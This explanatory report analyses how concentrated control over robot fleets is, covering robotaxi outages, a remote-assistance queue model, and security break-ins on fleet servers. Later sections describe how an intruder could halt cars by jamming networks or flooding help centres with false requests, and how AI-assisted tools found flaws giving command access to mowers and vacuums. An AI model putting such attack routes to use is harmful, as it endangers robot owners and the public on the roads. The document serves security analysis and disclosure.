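Pony.ai, a Chinese self-driving company, is deliberately leaving ownership of its robotaxis abroad to partners. They buy the vehicles and put them into operation, while Pony.ai collects a technology licence fee for the life of each one (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*). This fee suggests that Pony.ai will keep supplying the driving software to cars it does not own. 杨 writes that Uber and other partners have committed to more than 4,000 vehicles, but the company's own filing, Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), describes them as still under negotiation, so they should not be counted yet.

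*Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) describes a venture between Uber and the carmaker Lucid that plans at least 20,000 Lucid cars with Nuro's driving system. Passengers will book them through Uber. A count by make would assign all of these cars to Lucid. It makes more sense to count them under Uber for dispatch and under Nuro for driving software, even though Nuro may never own any of them.

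The cloud host is the easiest of the three to overlook. GeekWire reports that Amazon built DeepFleet with tools from its own cloud division. Agility's humanoid robots also take their tasks from a platform in Amazon's cloud, so Amazon could interrupt the work of robots that belong to Agility or its customers. Commanding those robots would be harder. If Agility kept its signing keys outside the cloud, Amazon could delay or delete a message but could not forge one that would be accepted by a robot that checks signatures. If the keys were stored in the cloud, Amazon's ability to forge commands would depend on how well Agility had protected the keys from Amazon.

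The state regulator, TxDMV, also has legal authority over every commercial driverless fleet in Texas. It can suspend or restrict an operator's authorisation, and suspending Waymo's would take 1,321 cars out of service in the state. The agency must first notify the company and give it time to correct the problem. If the company then doesn't request a review, the decision becomes final on the eleventh day. TxDMV can't stop the cars itself, so an operator that ignored the order would still control them.

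### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure how concentrated an industry is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first company's share of the total, s₂ is the second's, and so on. If three companies control 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the machines, then H = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the biggest company contributes about nine-tenths of H. H is 1 when one company controls all the machines, and 1/n when n companies control equal shares. At 0.54, control is therefore about as concentrated as it would be with 1.85 equal companies.

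Of the groups covered here, only American robotaxis have good enough data for this count. Platform Aeronaut, a fleet tracker, estimated that 6,184 were active in October 2026.

| Operator | Vehicles | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,471 | 72.3% | 0.523 |
| Tesla | 993 | 16.1% | 0.026 |
| Avride | 344 | 5.6% | 0.003 |
| Eight others together | 376 | 6.1% | 0.001 |
| Total | 6,184 | 100% | 0.55 |

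(The eight smaller operators' shares are squared separately before adding.)

The result holds even if Waymo's total is fairly far off. Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 in the same month. With that figure, the index falls only to 0.53. Tesla's number matters more because many of its cars may be idle. If only 100 of the 993 were in service, the index would rise to 0.72.

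The index also changes if cars are counted by who assigns their trips rather than by whose software drives them. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by metropolitan area, which put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The list marks Austin, with more than 300 cars, and Atlanta, with more than 200, as running through Uber. If Uber assigns the trips for these 500 cars, counting by dispatcher gives Waymo 3,971 cars and Uber 500, and the index drops from 0.55 to 0.45. Counting by driving software leaves it at 0.55, because a Waymo software update would still reach the cars in Austin and Atlanta. Using the dispatch figure to assess the risk of a bad update would therefore underestimate the concentration.

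The index depends even more on geography. In Platform Aeronaut's figures, Waymo has all 723 robotaxis in Arizona, so the index there is 1. Nevada has 109 from Motional, 65 from Zoox and 60 from Waymo, which gives 0.36. Judging by the five companies whose registrations Quartz (2026) listed, the Texas index was 0.42 in May because Avride already had 317 cars there. The local figure is the relevant one for a city council deciding how much to rely on robotaxis.

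The index is much lower worldwide. WeRide, another Chinese operator, had more than 1,800 vehicles on 31 July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), and Pony.ai reported 2,768 on 30 September. Adding both to the American fleets, and assuming Apollo Go has between 1,000 and 3,000 cars, gives an index between 0.22 and 0.24. This calculation is rough because the dates don't match and smaller operators are missing, but it suggests that no company controls most of the world's robotaxis. That could change, since Waymo aims for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

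The index is seriously limited as a measure of physical power because it uses each company's share of the machines and ignores how many machines there are. One company with all ten robots in a small town scores 1, while two companies with half a million robots each score 0.5. The index also treats the companies as independent. If they all used the same cloud host, the index would be 1 when calculated by host, even if it was low when calculated by owner.

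### Whether one command reaches Amazon's million robots

A total sets an upper limit on reach because a command cannot move machines that do not exist, provided the total includes every machine that might accept it. The reach of a particular command is

R = N × m × c × p

where N is the number of machines, m is the share whose type the command fits, c is the share of those that are connected, and p is the share of those that accept orders from the control point in question. Each of the last three is at most 1, so R cannot exceed N.

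For Amazon, m is certainly below 1 for most commands. The million robots include Hercules units that carry shelves over a marked grid, Proteus robots that move carts among people, and several kinds of arm that pick or sort goods, according to BTW Media, which adds that some types have worked in only one building. An arm bolted to the floor cannot carry out an order to drive to a loading door. Software for one type would presumably not run on another, so even a fully central release system might need a separate package for each.

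The main unknown is the value of p. A million robots divided evenly over 300 sites would be about 3,300 per site. That is a plausible size for one local system, since Fortune (2024) found thousands of mobile robots in a single storage system at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of the robots are of one type and 90 per cent of those are connected. For the same published total, a stolen account would reach about 2,100 robots if each site accepts commands only from its own controller, or 630,000 if all the sites accept a common controller.

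Amazon has records that would settle this, with a different record for each kind of command. For software, the company could show which signing keys its robots trust. If two robots in distant warehouses accept the same key, whoever holds it can sign software for more than one site, though not necessarily for all 300. The log of a routine release would be stronger evidence, since it should list the version, when each site installed it, how many robots confirmed the installation, and who approved it. Three hundred local approvals would suggest local control, while a single approval followed by installation everywhere would show that one decision could change the software across the whole fleet.

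The best record of how many machines a controller can stop would be the log of a drill in which someone halted several sites from one desk. Counting the machines a controller can dispatch would require a list of the permissions held by the accounts that assign tasks. The list would have to name people as well as accounts, because a person with an account limited to one building could hold 50 other accounts.

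### Warehouses, robotaxis and drones compared

Amazon's warehouse robots are the largest known fleet under one owner, but the evidence shows a single commander only within each site. If Amazon's 300 sites were equal in size and fully separate, a concentration index of its robots by commander would be 1/300, or about 0.003. If one software release reached them all, the index would be 1. No other fleet in the table has such a wide range of possible values, and knowing Amazon's share of all warehouse robots would not narrow it.

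Robotaxi fleets are tiny in comparison, but there is much stronger evidence that the companies can command their vehicles. Waymo has changed the software on thousands of cars and has withdrawn them from freeways in five metropolitan areas. For American robotaxis, 0.55 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the concentration of software control, assuming each operator can update its own cars. The partnerships with Uber will make the concentration of dispatch control harder to calculate.

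Drone ownership is dispersed, but control of the firmware is concentrated. If 100,000 people each own one drone of the same make, the index by owner is 0.00001 and the index by software signer is 1. The software figure is more relevant to commands from the maker, as DJI's compulsory Spark update shows. Ownership usually matters more for deciding where a drone flies, because a pilot has to launch it first, except when the drone is in a remotely operated dock.

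Nobody can responsibly give a percentage for all the world's robots, because the answer depends on whether robot vacuum cleaners and toy drones count, and many factory robots don't belong to any fleet platform. The fleets with a number in the table add up to about 1,012,000 machines. Waymo's cars, less than half of one per cent of that total, are the only ones for which the public record includes a software release covering a whole fleet. The rest have no known controller with demonstrated command of the whole fleet. Almost all of those machines are Amazon's, so a single release log from Amazon showing a fleet-wide update could put nearly the entire total in the same category as Waymo's cars.

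## Outages that stopped many machines at once

An outage can show what a fleet depends on. If a hundred machines stop together when a server, a radio link or a team of people becomes unavailable, they probably all relied on it, even if their operator had promised backups. Outages on public roads are also hard to keep secret, because anyone with a phone can film driverless cars stopped in a junction.

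| Event | Trigger | Machines affected | Duration | What the machines did | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 18 May 2022 | Lost contact with the fleet | All | 20 minutes | Stopped, some perhaps at the kerb | Internal documents; no reason given for the lost contact |
| Cruise, 28 June 2022 | Lost contact with a server | Nearly 60, share unknown | 90 minutes; one jam lasted about two hours | Stopped in lanes and crosswalks | Internal messages; no reason given for the lost contact |
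| Waymo, 20 December 2025 | Power cut, then too many requests for help | 829 cars in the area, 1,593 long stops | From about 5 p.m. into the night | Waited in place for an answer | Detailed, mostly from the company |
| Apollo Go, 31 March 2026 | "System failure" | At least 100, perhaps a tenth of the city's fleet | Nearly two hours for some passengers | Stopped in lanes | Weak |
| Amazon, 7 December 2021 | Cloud fault | Unknown | Several hours | Drivers with stored routes carried on | Good for the cloud fault, none for robots |
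| Amazon, 20 October 2025 | Cloud fault | Unknown | About three hours, with effects for most of the day | Unknown | Good for the cloud fault, weak for warehouses |

### Cruise's lost connections in 2022

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, carried passengers in driverless Chevrolet Bolts in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On the evening of 18 May 2022 it lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the passengers. They also lost access to the system that remote operators were supposed to use to steer stranded cars to the side of the road.

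A Cruise spokesperson said that the cars had been able to pull over that evening using fallback systems. The documents describe cars stopped in the street. The two accounts may be true of different cars, but Cruise published nothing that would settle the question.

Over a 90-minute period on 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars around San Francisco stopped after losing contact with a company server. An eyewitness saw as many as 20 of them motionless for about two hours at one junction, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). Near Golden Gate Park, other Cruise cars hemmed in two drivers and a paratransit bus, and one of the drivers got out by driving over the median kerb. Six or seven employees came to the larger jam and moved the cars by hand, according to a Reddit post cited in The Drive's *A Swarm of Self-Driving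 Cruise Taxis Blocked San Francisco Traffic for Hours* (2022). A crew that size would make little progress with several hundred stopped cars spread across a city.

Cruise said publicly that an "issue" had caused some vehicles to "cluster together", but did not explain what the issue was. WIRED traced the June stoppage to the lost server connection, but not to what had broken the connection. An anonymous employee had written to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in May that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes needed a tow truck to recover them. A little over two weeks after the May outage, the CPUC nevertheless approved Cruise's permit to charge for rides. It did not say whether it had considered the letter.

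These two outages are the clearest cases of direct dependence on a server. The cars had their own sensors and driving software, yet dozens of them stopped in traffic when they lost the server. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over and switch on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem, but on 28 June many evidently switched on the lights without pulling over.

### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

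The best-documented outage began with a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation on 20 December 2025. Fortune reported that the fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a confirmation request to remote assistance before it proceeds, and it doesn't move until an agent answers. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.

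Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that the volume of requests from its cars had caused the delays. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had earlier suspected that the blackout had knocked out phone service and cut the cars off from their helpers. Waymo's explanation fits the evidence better, since cars without a connection could not have sent so many requests, although some may also have had poor reception. If Waymo is right, the servers and the driving software kept working throughout, but the cars sent more requests than the few dozen people they all relied on could handle.

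Waymo's filing and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), together give a fairly full timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
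| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

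The company reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Axios put the whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so roughly five cars in six were exposed to the blackout. The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. But more than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

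Some later accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, also counted over 1,500 stalled vehicles. Waymo had far fewer cars than that in the area, so many of them must have stopped more than once. The total also includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those caused by ordinary congestion.

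A company spokesperson said that Waymo personnel or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved at least two more. SFMTA counted at least four cases in which first responders had to move cars. SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records are incomplete, since staff in an emergency have more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents. The records still include 42 separate incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

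The most serious delay was to the ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's staff shortage thus created a second queue, of city employees trying to report the effects of the first. The hotline had failed before, during a smaller emergency in June 2025, when Waymo responded only after the mayor sent a text message.

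At a CPUC hearing in January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of blocked emergency vehicles but declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released the totals, but not where the stops happened or how long they lasted. A stop of 121 seconds and a stop of an hour count the same in the total of 1,593, so the figure is a poor measure of how much road the cars blocked and for how long.

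### The order to pull over, and whether it came too late

When Waymo suspended service, it directed its fleet to pull over and park, then called the cars back to their depots in waves. The recall sent many of the cars to places Waymo had chosen, whereas the company's freeway pause only closed roads to them. It is therefore one of the few recorded cases of large-scale central dispatch, although a depot is a robotaxi's most ordinary destination.

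Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo could not handle so many requests for help from its cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road immediately.

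Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals before about 5 p.m., which would mean it acted within an hour of the trouble starting. The car that blocked firefighters at 2:20 p.m. weakens this defence slightly, but one badly placed car is not much reason to close a service. A better argument for acting early is that a car ordered back to its depot at 5:55 p.m. still had to cross dark junctions on the way, and might have had to request confirmation at each one. This probably helps explain why the city's reports peaked after the suspension. If Waymo had given the order two hours earlier, agents would still have had time to answer these requests.

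Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, questioned the fallback in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A minimal risk condition is supposed to be a safe state, and he has argued for years that the industry's definition should set a minimum standard for it. A car that pauses in a live lane, which a human driver would not do, arguably falls below such a standard. Smith also noticed from the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order, which would be difficult for a system that handles each car's request separately.

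### A worked example of the queue

Waymo has not published its request rates for that evening, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a service that normally answers in seconds can fall behind. If 70 agents, Waymo's figure for its worldwide staff on duty, each take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes.

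The backlog would not really grow so steadily, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send a new request. Let S be the number of stopped cars, and suppose that each car asks again five minutes after its last answer. While all the agents are busy, S changes every minute by

(1,000 − S) / 5 − 140

This is zero when S = 300, so the fleet settles with 700 cars moving and 300 stopped. Agents are helping 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 230 are in the queue. Since 140 stopped cars start moving again every minute, each car is stopped for 300/140 minutes, or about two minutes and nine seconds, every time it requests help.

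Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference.

| Assumption | Cars stopped at any moment | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| Each answer takes 60 seconds | 650 | 9.3 minutes |
| 100 agents instead of 70 | 91 | 0.5 minutes |
| Cars ask every ten minutes | 48 | 0.5 minutes |

Doubling the time per answer more than quadruples the wait. Answers may well take longer in a real blackout because the scenes are more confusing. Adding 30 agents would remove the queue, apart from random bunching, and so would software that halved the number of requests from cars.

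The example is harsher than what happened in San Francisco. At 140 stops a minute, each lasting just over two minutes, the invented fleet would record 1,593 long stops in less than 12 minutes. Waymo's cars took 11 hours to record that many. The actual overload must have been much milder or much shorter, but it still held up an ambulance.

The example also leaves out cars blocked by other waiting cars, which would make matters worse. If an agent answers a blocked car before the one in front of it has moved, the blocked car cannot use the answer and may have to ask again. Smith warned that poor handling of a queue can make delays keep growing beyond what the shortage of agents alone would produce.

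### Waymo's changes, and a jam without an outage

Waymo told the CPUC that it had made two changes to address the queue. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals spike, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. In the example above, this corresponds to cars sending requests every ten minutes instead of every five, with no extra agents.

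The second change makes the cars rely less on remote assistants but more on one central setting. When a person or program at Waymo marks a district, all the cars there cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. If the mark is wrong, they all act on the same mistake. If the connection fails before the mark arrives, the cars presumably go back to requesting remote help, but their requests can't get through.

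At a city supervisors' hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described further steps, including extra training for hotline staff, a system for ranking problems by urgency, and more staff for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company's representative could not commit to that. Waymo had kept a dispatcher waiting for most of an hour; since July 2026, a state law has required operators to connect first responders with a human within 30 seconds.

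In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, call for extra permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. The example gives some support to tying the permit requirement to fleet size, because the same 70 agents would have had no queue with 500 cars instead of 1,000.

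On 4 July 2026 Waymo's cars jammed part of San Francisco again, this time without a power cut. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that several ran out of battery in the gridlock. The head of the local firefighters' union said that when the first car in a long line does not know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". No server or agent had to fail. The cars got stuck together because they ran the same software and chose the same place to wait. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that they can cope with large crowds before deploying their cars.

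### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped on elevated expressways. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars, but nobody was injured.

Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that at least 100 cars were affected, a figure that comes from one traffic police officer in a video. The usual figure for the city's fleet, over 1,000, dates from late 2024 and appears in a computer-generated summary of Caixin's article. Together these figures put the affected share at about 10 per cent, but the first is a minimum and the second was more than a year old. If the share was that low, the fault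 is unlikely to have been one that stops every car at once. Perhaps it affected one group of servers or one part of the phone network, or perhaps most of the fleet was parked.

Four kinds of explanation are in circulation, and they do not have equal weight.

- **The police statement.** It gave a preliminary judgement of "system failure" and said that the investigation was continuing. That rules out very little, since the system could include the cars, the servers and the network between them.
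- **Messages to passengers.** Lu Guanggu, whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, heard an automated voice blame a "network issue" about half an hour after his car stopped, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Another passenger's screen reported an abnormality in the driving system, and only the person who answered the emergency button mentioned a network fault. A recorded message that operators play to worried passengers is not a diagnosis.
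- **Outside experts.** Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. An unnamed industry source told the news site The Paper that an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check. The two ideas are compatible, since a lost connection could have been the unexpected event.
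- **Press shorthand.** By August some Chinese reports simply called the event a cloud system failure, among them ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). They cited no finding that would justify the certainty.

An official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), which mentions no published official finding. The Wuhan outage involved more cars than either of Cruise's, and the public knows less about it.

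Lu said that his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system had responded. If he was right about the order of events, the car could still move, and somebody or something was able to move it. This sequence fits a car that had stopped because of a rule about lost contact better than one whose driving software had crashed. But it is one passenger's recollection, and the car may have recovered by itself at about that moment.

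The emergency support failed much as Waymo's hotline had. One passenger told reporters that the system cut off repeated presses of the emergency button and that the official customer line answered only after more than 20 calls. Passengers could open the doors, but on an expressway at night several preferred to stay inside. Zhu argued that cars in this situation should pull over to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes, which Cruise had promised four years earlier that its cars would do.

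### China's permit freeze and the return to Wuhan

A few weeks after the outage, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide. Companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Cars that already had permits could keep running. The suspension also applied to Pony.ai and WeRide, which had no part in Baidu's failure, so an outage at one company slowed the growth of all its competitors.

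*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that the freeze had ended and authorisations were available again after several months. On 21 July, Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, announced a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) presents that licence as part of a gradual resumption.

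On 4 August the Chinese government published its first mandatory national safety standard for vehicles that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the standard takes effect in July 2027 and requires companies to manage safety after deployment as well as during design. That requirement could cover server failures and overloaded hotlines, but the published summary does not mention either or link the standard to Wuhan.

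Apollo Go reappeared in three outlying districts of Wuhan in early August. Passengers in one district completed trips normally, while in another the app accepted orders but no car came. The service was avoiding the crowded centre, where a second mass stoppage would have done the most damage.

### Amazon's warehouses and the cloud failures of 2021 and 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computers to much of the internet and also runs Amazon's own logistics, so an AWS outage can disrupt those logistics too.

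On 7 December 2021, an AWS fault began at about 10 a.m. US Eastern time. *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* (Soper, 2021), citing four people familiar with the operation, reported that delivery drivers could not get routes or packages and vans stood idle. Two delivery firms told drivers who already had a route to put their phones in flight mode and stay logged in so that the app would keep the stored route. This did not help drivers without a route. Warehouse robots that use VDA 5050 similarly keep the released part of their route when they lose their connection.

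Soper's sources described drivers and an app, not robots. The outage shows that Amazon's deliveries depended on AWS in 2021, but it is not direct evidence of what happened on the warehouse floor.

The AWS failure of 20 October 2025 started shortly after midnight and lasted about three hours, with after-effects through much of the day. Amazon traced it to a fault in DNS, the internet's address system, that affected a database service in its oldest and largest data-centre region. GeekWire reported that Amazon's fulfilment systems run on AWS, and quoted Reddit posts in which workers described downtime in warehouses. One wrote of spending a whole ten-hour shift waiting in "a constant state of readiness".

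The cause of this outage is well established because Amazon identified it. The only evidence for the warehouse downtime is workers' posts, which Amazon did not confirm or deny to GeekWire. None of the quoted posts mentions robots. Workers may have been idle because the system that sends orders to the warehouse had stopped, leaving the robots able to move but with nothing to fetch. If so, a local controller would not have helped much, because it would have had no work to assign.

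If several warehouses lost work at the same time, that would show that they share a cloud service above the site level, but not that they share a controller. A site can depend on a service that has no way to command its robots. The outage is therefore a reason to look more closely at whether one command can reach robots at all 300 of Amazon's sites, but it doesn't settle the question.

### What an intruder could copy from an outage

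In these cases, the operators mostly lost control of their machines, and nobody else gained it. Cruise's staff, for example, lost access to remote steering. The stoppage of a hundred cars in Wuhan is therefore evidence that the cars shared a dependency and had a bad fallback, but not that an intruder could have driven any of them away.

The outages are better evidence that an intruder could stop the cars, perhaps by jamming a phone network or flooding a remote-assistance centre with false requests. A substation fire was enough to stop cars in San Francisco. Such an attacker could choose when the cars stopped, but not where each one did, and would have no further influence over them once staff had towed them away.

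How much harm such an attack could do depends largely on what a car does when its request for help goes unanswered. An operator could program its cars to wait at a dark junction for 30 seconds and then proceed as at a four-way stop. That would keep junctions clear in a blackout, but it would also send cars across in exactly the situations where their software's confidence had been too low to cross without help. The operator could instead program them to park, which is safer if they can reach a parking place without crossing another dark junction. Waymo has not said how long its cars now wait.

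## Security tests and break-ins on robot fleet servers

In March 2017 Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas, sent a command from his home in North Carolina through Tesla's fleet server and made a car in California move. This is the clearest published case of an outsider using a manufacturer's platform to move a machine. The table lists five later cases in which researchers got into a server or remote-access service that connects many robots but demonstrated less movement or none. For comparison, it also includes a Bluetooth flaw that involved no server.

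| Case | Reach | Command depth | Movement shown | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2017 | Any car in the fleet | Move directly, over a few dozen feet | Yes, one car | Hours for the main flaw, days for the rest |
| Aethon hospital robots, 2022 | All robots at a hospital, at several hospitals | Move directly | Claimed, without details | About four months |
| Unitree Go1 robot dogs, 2025 | 1,919 devices over time, two of them active | Replace software | No | Service closed around the time of disclosure |
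| Unitree Bluetooth flaw, 2025 | Robots within radio range | Replace software | A reboot | More than four months |
| Pudu service robots, 2025 | Perhaps over 100,000 | Dispatch | No | 17 days at most |
| DJI Romo vacuums, 2026 | About 6,700 | Move directly | Claimed, tested with a friend | About two weeks for the main flaw |
| Hookii mowers, 2026 | 267 | Unclear | No | Unknown |

Proof that a server accepts a command covers only the first stage in getting a robot to act. The server must then deliver the command, and the robot's own software must recognise it and allow it in the robot's present state. A robot that is charging or in manual mode may not carry out a valid command.

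Researchers often have a good reason not to test the commands they discover. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), on the Aethon robots, explains that the company's staff did not try most of the actions they had found because doing so in a working hospital would have been dangerous. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a command would have failed.

### Three consumer robots and an AI tool

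In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner with CAI, an AI tool for finding security flaws. Several of them work at Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI.

The researchers gave CAI only the name of each product. CAI looked for the robot's network and radio connections, searched them for weaknesses, and wrote working attacks where it could. A person supervised throughout and intervened when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers. The researchers call the discoveries autonomous, but they also write that human operators guided the process, so "AI-assisted" is the safer description.

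| Product | Flaws found | Main route for commands | What the tests confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | The maker's server | Permission to send commands to 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth | Connection without a login, and access to owners' records |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Bluetooth | 16 working commands, including motor control |

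The Hookii mower had a maintenance service that was open to anyone on the same local network. Through it, CAI found the password that every mower used for Hookii's message broker. The broker's administrator account also still had its default login. With that access, CAI listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send a command to any of them.

Unlike the published totals for larger fleets, 267 counts only connected machines. Hookii may well have sold more mowers than that.

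Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not report that any mower moved, nor do they list the commands the mowers accept. They had a Neomow to test, so they could have sent it a harmless command through Hookii's server, such as to move one metre, to find out whether the server could direct a mower as well as pass messages to it.

They found that another client, at an outside internet address, had stayed connected to the broker for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The client could have belonged to a developer working for Hookii or to an intruder who had found the same weakness earlier. Turning off the home Wi-Fi would not isolate the mower, because it has its own mobile-phone connection, which owners have no documented way to disable.

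The other two robots raise more immediate safety concerns, but an attacker would have to be near them, whereas Hookii's server accepted commands for mowers anywhere. The exoskeleton's app contains 177 Bluetooth commands, some of which control the motors that help its wearer walk. The researchers suspected from reading the code that certain values could reverse a motor setting, but they did not confirm this with a working attack. The window cleaner clings to glass by suction, which an attacker within about 70 metres might be able to switch off.

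In all, the AI-assisted tests found 38 flaws in about seven hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours, which would make the tool nearly five times as fast. These figures do not support the paper's opening claim that finding the flaws would once have taken months of specialised research. A separate human team needed only about five hours to get similar results on the exoskeleton. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the times under controlled conditions.

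The researchers tried to report the flaws to all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers. The paper does not mention a fix from any of the three.

### Romo and Pudu: a valid login for other people's robots

AI tools may matter more because they help non-experts find such flaws than because they help experts find them faster. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, is not a security professional. He wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller, and used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers.

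The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that Azdoufal connected to DJI's broker with his own robot's access token, a digital key. The broker checked that the token was genuine but not which robots its holder was entitled to reach. During a demonstration for a reporter, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. Given only the serial number of a colleague's Romo, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room and had 80 per cent of its battery left. He also obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

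Azdoufal said that he could also drive other people's robots and had tested this with a friend. The reporter did not see him do this because DJI had blocked that kind of access before the demonstration. DroneXL (2026) predicted that footage of him driving strangers' vacuum cleaners would be shown in Congress, but The Verge mentions no such footage.

DJI said it had found the fault itself in late January and released fixes on 8 and 10 February. The first fix missed some of its servers. About half an hour before thousands of robots appeared on Azdoufal's screen, a spokesperson told the reporter that the problem was resolved. The company also stressed that the robots' connections had always been encrypted. Encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers on its way to the server, but it does not prevent the server from letting another logged-in user read it.

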